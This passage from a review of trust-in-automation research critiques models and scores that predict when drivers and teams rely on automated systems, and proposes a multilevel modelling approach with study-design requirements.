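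These models describe groups better than individuals. Participants reported only whether they trusted the machine, and the researchers averaged many people's answers to get a continuous level. A level of 0.7 can therefore mean that 70 per cent of people trusted the machine, not that each person trusted it moderately. Nationality and gender are also poor substitutes for a measure of each person's expectations.

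### A trust score built from risk and use

All these models need trust ratings. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues instead propose trust scores that researchers could calculate from a log of successes, failures and use. The scores depend on relative risk, the failure rate under automation divided by the failure rate under manual control. If the automation fails at 10 per cent of its tasks and the person at 5 per cent of hers, relative risk is 2. The proposed scores are

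short-timescale trust = relative risk × instant reliance

intermediate-timescale trust = average relative risk × reliance × p

where p is the share of all lost points that the person lost while the automation was on. Total trust is the sum of the two scores and a term for the environment, which the researchers leave for later work. They also leave out long-timescale trust.

Surprisingly, these formulas give a driver a higher short-timescale trust score when the automation is worse, if her use stays the same. Suppose she turned off lane-keeping a while ago and her instant reliance is now 0.75. Her score is 1.5 if relative risk is 2, but 0.375 if relative risk is 0.5. While the automation is on, instant reliance is always 1, so the score equals relative risk and rises every time the automation fails. A driver who never turns off flawless automation gets a score of zero.

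The intermediate score can rise even when people sensibly use automation less. Suppose a driver uses good automated lane-keeping, with a relative risk of 0.5, for 80 per cent of a trip. If tasks arrive evenly and every failure loses the same number of points, two-thirds of her lost points come from the automation, and her score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.67, or 0.27. On another trip the automation is much worse, with a relative risk of 2, and she uses it only 40 per cent of the time. Now 57 per cent of her lost points come from the automation, and her score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.57, or 0.46.

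Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that their intermediate score is high when the automation performs badly. A possible defence is that using automation despite a risk reveals trust. According to Mayer and colleagues, people take a risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Someone who leaves the automation on although it fails twice as often as she does must therefore trust it a good deal, whereas someone may need little trust to use very safe automation.

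But this argument establishes only a minimum level of trust. Someone who uses safe automation may trust it completely but get a low score because she hasn't had a chance to show it. The argument also applies only when people know the risk, whereas the formula counts all failures, including ones they didn't notice. A driver who hasn't realised how often her car drifts isn't knowingly taking that risk. The product of risk and use is probably more helpful as a warning of possible misuse than as a measure of trust.

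Relative risk is also hard to calculate. It is undefined when the person makes no mistakes under manual control. Over a short interval, she may have used only one mode, so there is no failure rate for the other.

In the convoy experiment, researchers calculated relative risk by dividing the total points lost under automation by the total lost under manual control plus 1, which avoided dividing by zero. They didn't adjust for the time spent in each mode. Suppose a driver loses one point a minute in either mode and uses the automation for eight minutes out of ten. Her relative risk is 8/(2 + 1), or about 2.7, although the two modes are equally risky. This may explain why, after roughly the first four minutes of the trials, average relative risk was higher for reliable automation than for unreliable automation. Drivers used the reliable versions more, so they had more time to lose points with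 them.

### Predicting use from the scores

In a poster, Bustamante Orellana and Kang used data from the 16 convoy drivers to try to predict automation use from trust scores. They estimated trust at the two shorter timescales from weighted sums of performance, relative risk and reliance, rather than from the products above. They then trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The forests were more accurate when they included the trust scores, and the short-timescale score was the most important input.

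This result is partly circular unless Bustamante Orellana and Kang separated past reliance from the use that the model had to predict, which they do not report doing. A score that includes instant reliance can show whether the automation is on at that moment. Using the score from a moment earlier only partly solves this, because the automation is usually still in the same state. If a driver switches the automation on or off every 30 seconds and the model predicts one second ahead, always predicting "no change" is right about 97 per cent of the time.

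Bustamante Orellana and Kang also chose the weights that made the scores predict use most accurately, so accurate predictions are not independent evidence that the scores measure trust. Some of the scores look odd. According to them, the low performers trusted unreliable speed control the most and the high performers the least, even though the high performers had used it about three times as much.

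In *Machine learning for automation usage prediction*, Bustamante Orellana, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied the same drivers but predicted their use of automation from workload, the environment, performance and risk. Random forests correctly predicted use more than 79 per cent of the time for every type of automation. Workload was the most important factor and risk the least important.

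Leaving reliance out of the inputs makes this a better test, but relative risk can reintroduce it indirectly. As calculated for the convoy drivers, relative risk depends partly on how long the automation was on. The accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. Drivers had reliable speed control on about 77 per cent of the time, so always predicting "on" would be right about that often. For unreliable full automation, always predicting "off" would be right about 68 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 79 per cent is more impressive there.

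A fairer test would use only information from before each decision, exclude all data from some drivers during training so the model can be tested on them, and count how many switches the model correctly predicts. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time but misses every switch doesn't help explain why people take over.

### Trust, risk and workload together

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, model trust, perceived risk and workload as three quantities that change smoothly, while the automation is either on or off. Past use is not an input, which avoids the circularity above. For trust, the equation is

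T(k + 1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c

where k counts seconds and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form with their own values of a, b and c. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if her trust is above a personal threshold, or her perceived risk is below one, or her workload is above one.

The value of a sets the timescale. A disturbance shrinks by half in 69 seconds if a is 0.99, but within 7 seconds if a is 0.9. In the fitted models, perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest. Construction zones tended to lower trust and raise perceived risk and workload.

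(Jeevanandam and Jain interpret the positive values of c as steady increases over time. But when a is below 1 and the road is clear, the equation settles at c/(1 − a), so c must be positive just to keep ratings above zero.)

The data came from 16 people in a driving simulator. They rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident while the simulation paused at intersections, and could turn the automation on or off whenever they liked. The model reproduced all three ratings to within 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for nine people, and matched their use of the automation more than 80 per cent of the time for 13. It met both standards for seven.

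Some of these successes were easy. For two of the 13 drivers, the model predicted one mode throughout and was always right, so those drivers never switched.

In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second, for the seven people it had described well. Its predictions of use were right more than 80 per cent of the time for four of them. For one of these four, it predicted all three of her takeovers in the second half. For two others, its predictions of use were right only about 40 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. One reason is that some drivers' ratings barely changed in the first half, so the model couldn't learn what would change them.

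The rule for using automation may be too simple, because any one condition is enough for a driver to use it. Under this rule, a driver whose trust is above her threshold will never take over, however dangerous the road looks, which conflicts with the idea that people weigh trust against risk. Workload affected use of the automation for only one person, but drivers had no second task to keep them busy.

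The experiment also couldn't show how people learn from failures, because the automation never failed. (For the same reason, the scores based on relative risk would have been zero or undefined for every driver, whatever they thought of the car.)

### Trust in teams on long missions

People also learn about automation from one another. *TIP* (2023) models teams of several people and several robots. It uses an idea from online reputation systems, in which a buyer can learn about an unfamiliar seller from other buyers' experiences. A team member could likewise use her teammates' experiences to form an opinion of a robot she has never worked with.

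Renata and Lee (2026), in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated team members who take turns with the automation, learn from their own experience and talk to each other. Their trust did not converge over time, which is consistent with data from real teams, and small early differences could lead to very different outcomes. Renata and Lee point out that studies supporting the idea that talking about the automation gradually brings a team's opinions together typically last only hours or days.

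Using automation could itself cause people's trust to diverge. Suppose two astronauts start with equal trust, but one sees the automation fail the first time she uses it. She then uses it less and so has fewer chances to see it succeed, while her colleague's trust keeps growing. A model that treated them as independent people with fixed dispositions could not explain the gap, because their propensity-to-trust scores could be identical. On a mission lasting years, researchers would need to record who used the automation, what happened and who talked to whom.

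### How a multilevel model would work

A multilevel model is a statistical model for data in groups within groups, such as decisions within sessions and sessions within people. It could divide trust into parts that match the three timescales:

trust at one moment = overall average + person's usual difference + session's difference + momentary difference

A propensity questionnaire would help predict the person's usual difference. Experience with the automation would help predict the session's difference, and risk and workload would help predict the momentary difference.

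This division also limits how well any questionnaire can predict a single rating. Suppose half of the variance in trust ratings comes from lasting differences between people, 30 per cent from sessions and 20 per cent from moments. Even a perfect measure of those lasting differences would correlate at most 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with a single rating. A lower correlation wouldn't necessarily mean that the questionnaire was bad.

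A second equation would link trust to decisions. In a simplified version with invented weights,

log odds of using the automation = 0.5 + 0.3 × propensity + 0.05 × session trust − 0.6 × perceived risk

Log odds express a probability in a form that lets researchers add up separate influences. Zero corresponds to 50 per cent, and higher values to higher probabilities. Propensity is the difference from the average person on a five-point scale. Session trust and perceived risk are differences from the driver's own average, with trust measured on a 100-point scale and risk on a 10-point scale. The table follows one driver as the model includes more influences.

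| What the model takes into account | Log odds | Chance of using the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the overall average | 0.5 | 62% |
| Her propensity is 1 point above average | 0.8 | 69% |
| Her trust this session is also 10 points above her usual level | 1.3 | 79% |
| Heavy rain also raises perceived risk by 3 points | −0.5 | 38% |

A realistic version would also include self-confidence, workload, whether the automation was already on, and each person's unexplained leaning for or against it. It should also allow the effect of propensity to trust to shrink with experience. Researchers could then test whether starting expectations fade, as Guo and Yang's model implies, or keep their influence, as in the model by Akash and colleagues.

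Estimating all this would take data that most experiments don't collect:

- **Many people.** Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between propensity and usual trust would take about 85 people (with the conventional 80 per cent chance of success). If 100 people each made 20 decisions in six sessions, researchers would have 12,000 decisions but still only 100 propensity scores.
- **Several sessions over days or weeks.** *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles* describes an experiment with two drives a week apart. Trust changed differently in the two drives, although a single model might account for both. Two sessions are enough to detect a difference, but not to show whether trust is still rising or has levelled off.
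- **Ratings close to decisions.** Asking about trust, risk and workload at a random third of the decisions would limit interruptions, and the model could estimate the missing values. Some moments need at least two trust questions, to separate real changes from careless answers.
- **Independent changes in conditions.** Researchers would need to vary automation reliability, workload and risk separately, or the model couldn't tell their effects apart.
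- **A reason for each switch.** The log should distinguish voluntary switches from requests and forced handovers.

How researchers should test the model depends on its purpose. A car that adapts to its owner has to predict her next decisions from her earlier ones, so researchers should hold back her later sessions for testing. A manufacturer that wants to know how new customers will use a system needs predictions for people who aren't in the training data, so researchers should hold back all the data from some participants. At first, the only data available for a new customer will be questionnaire answers.
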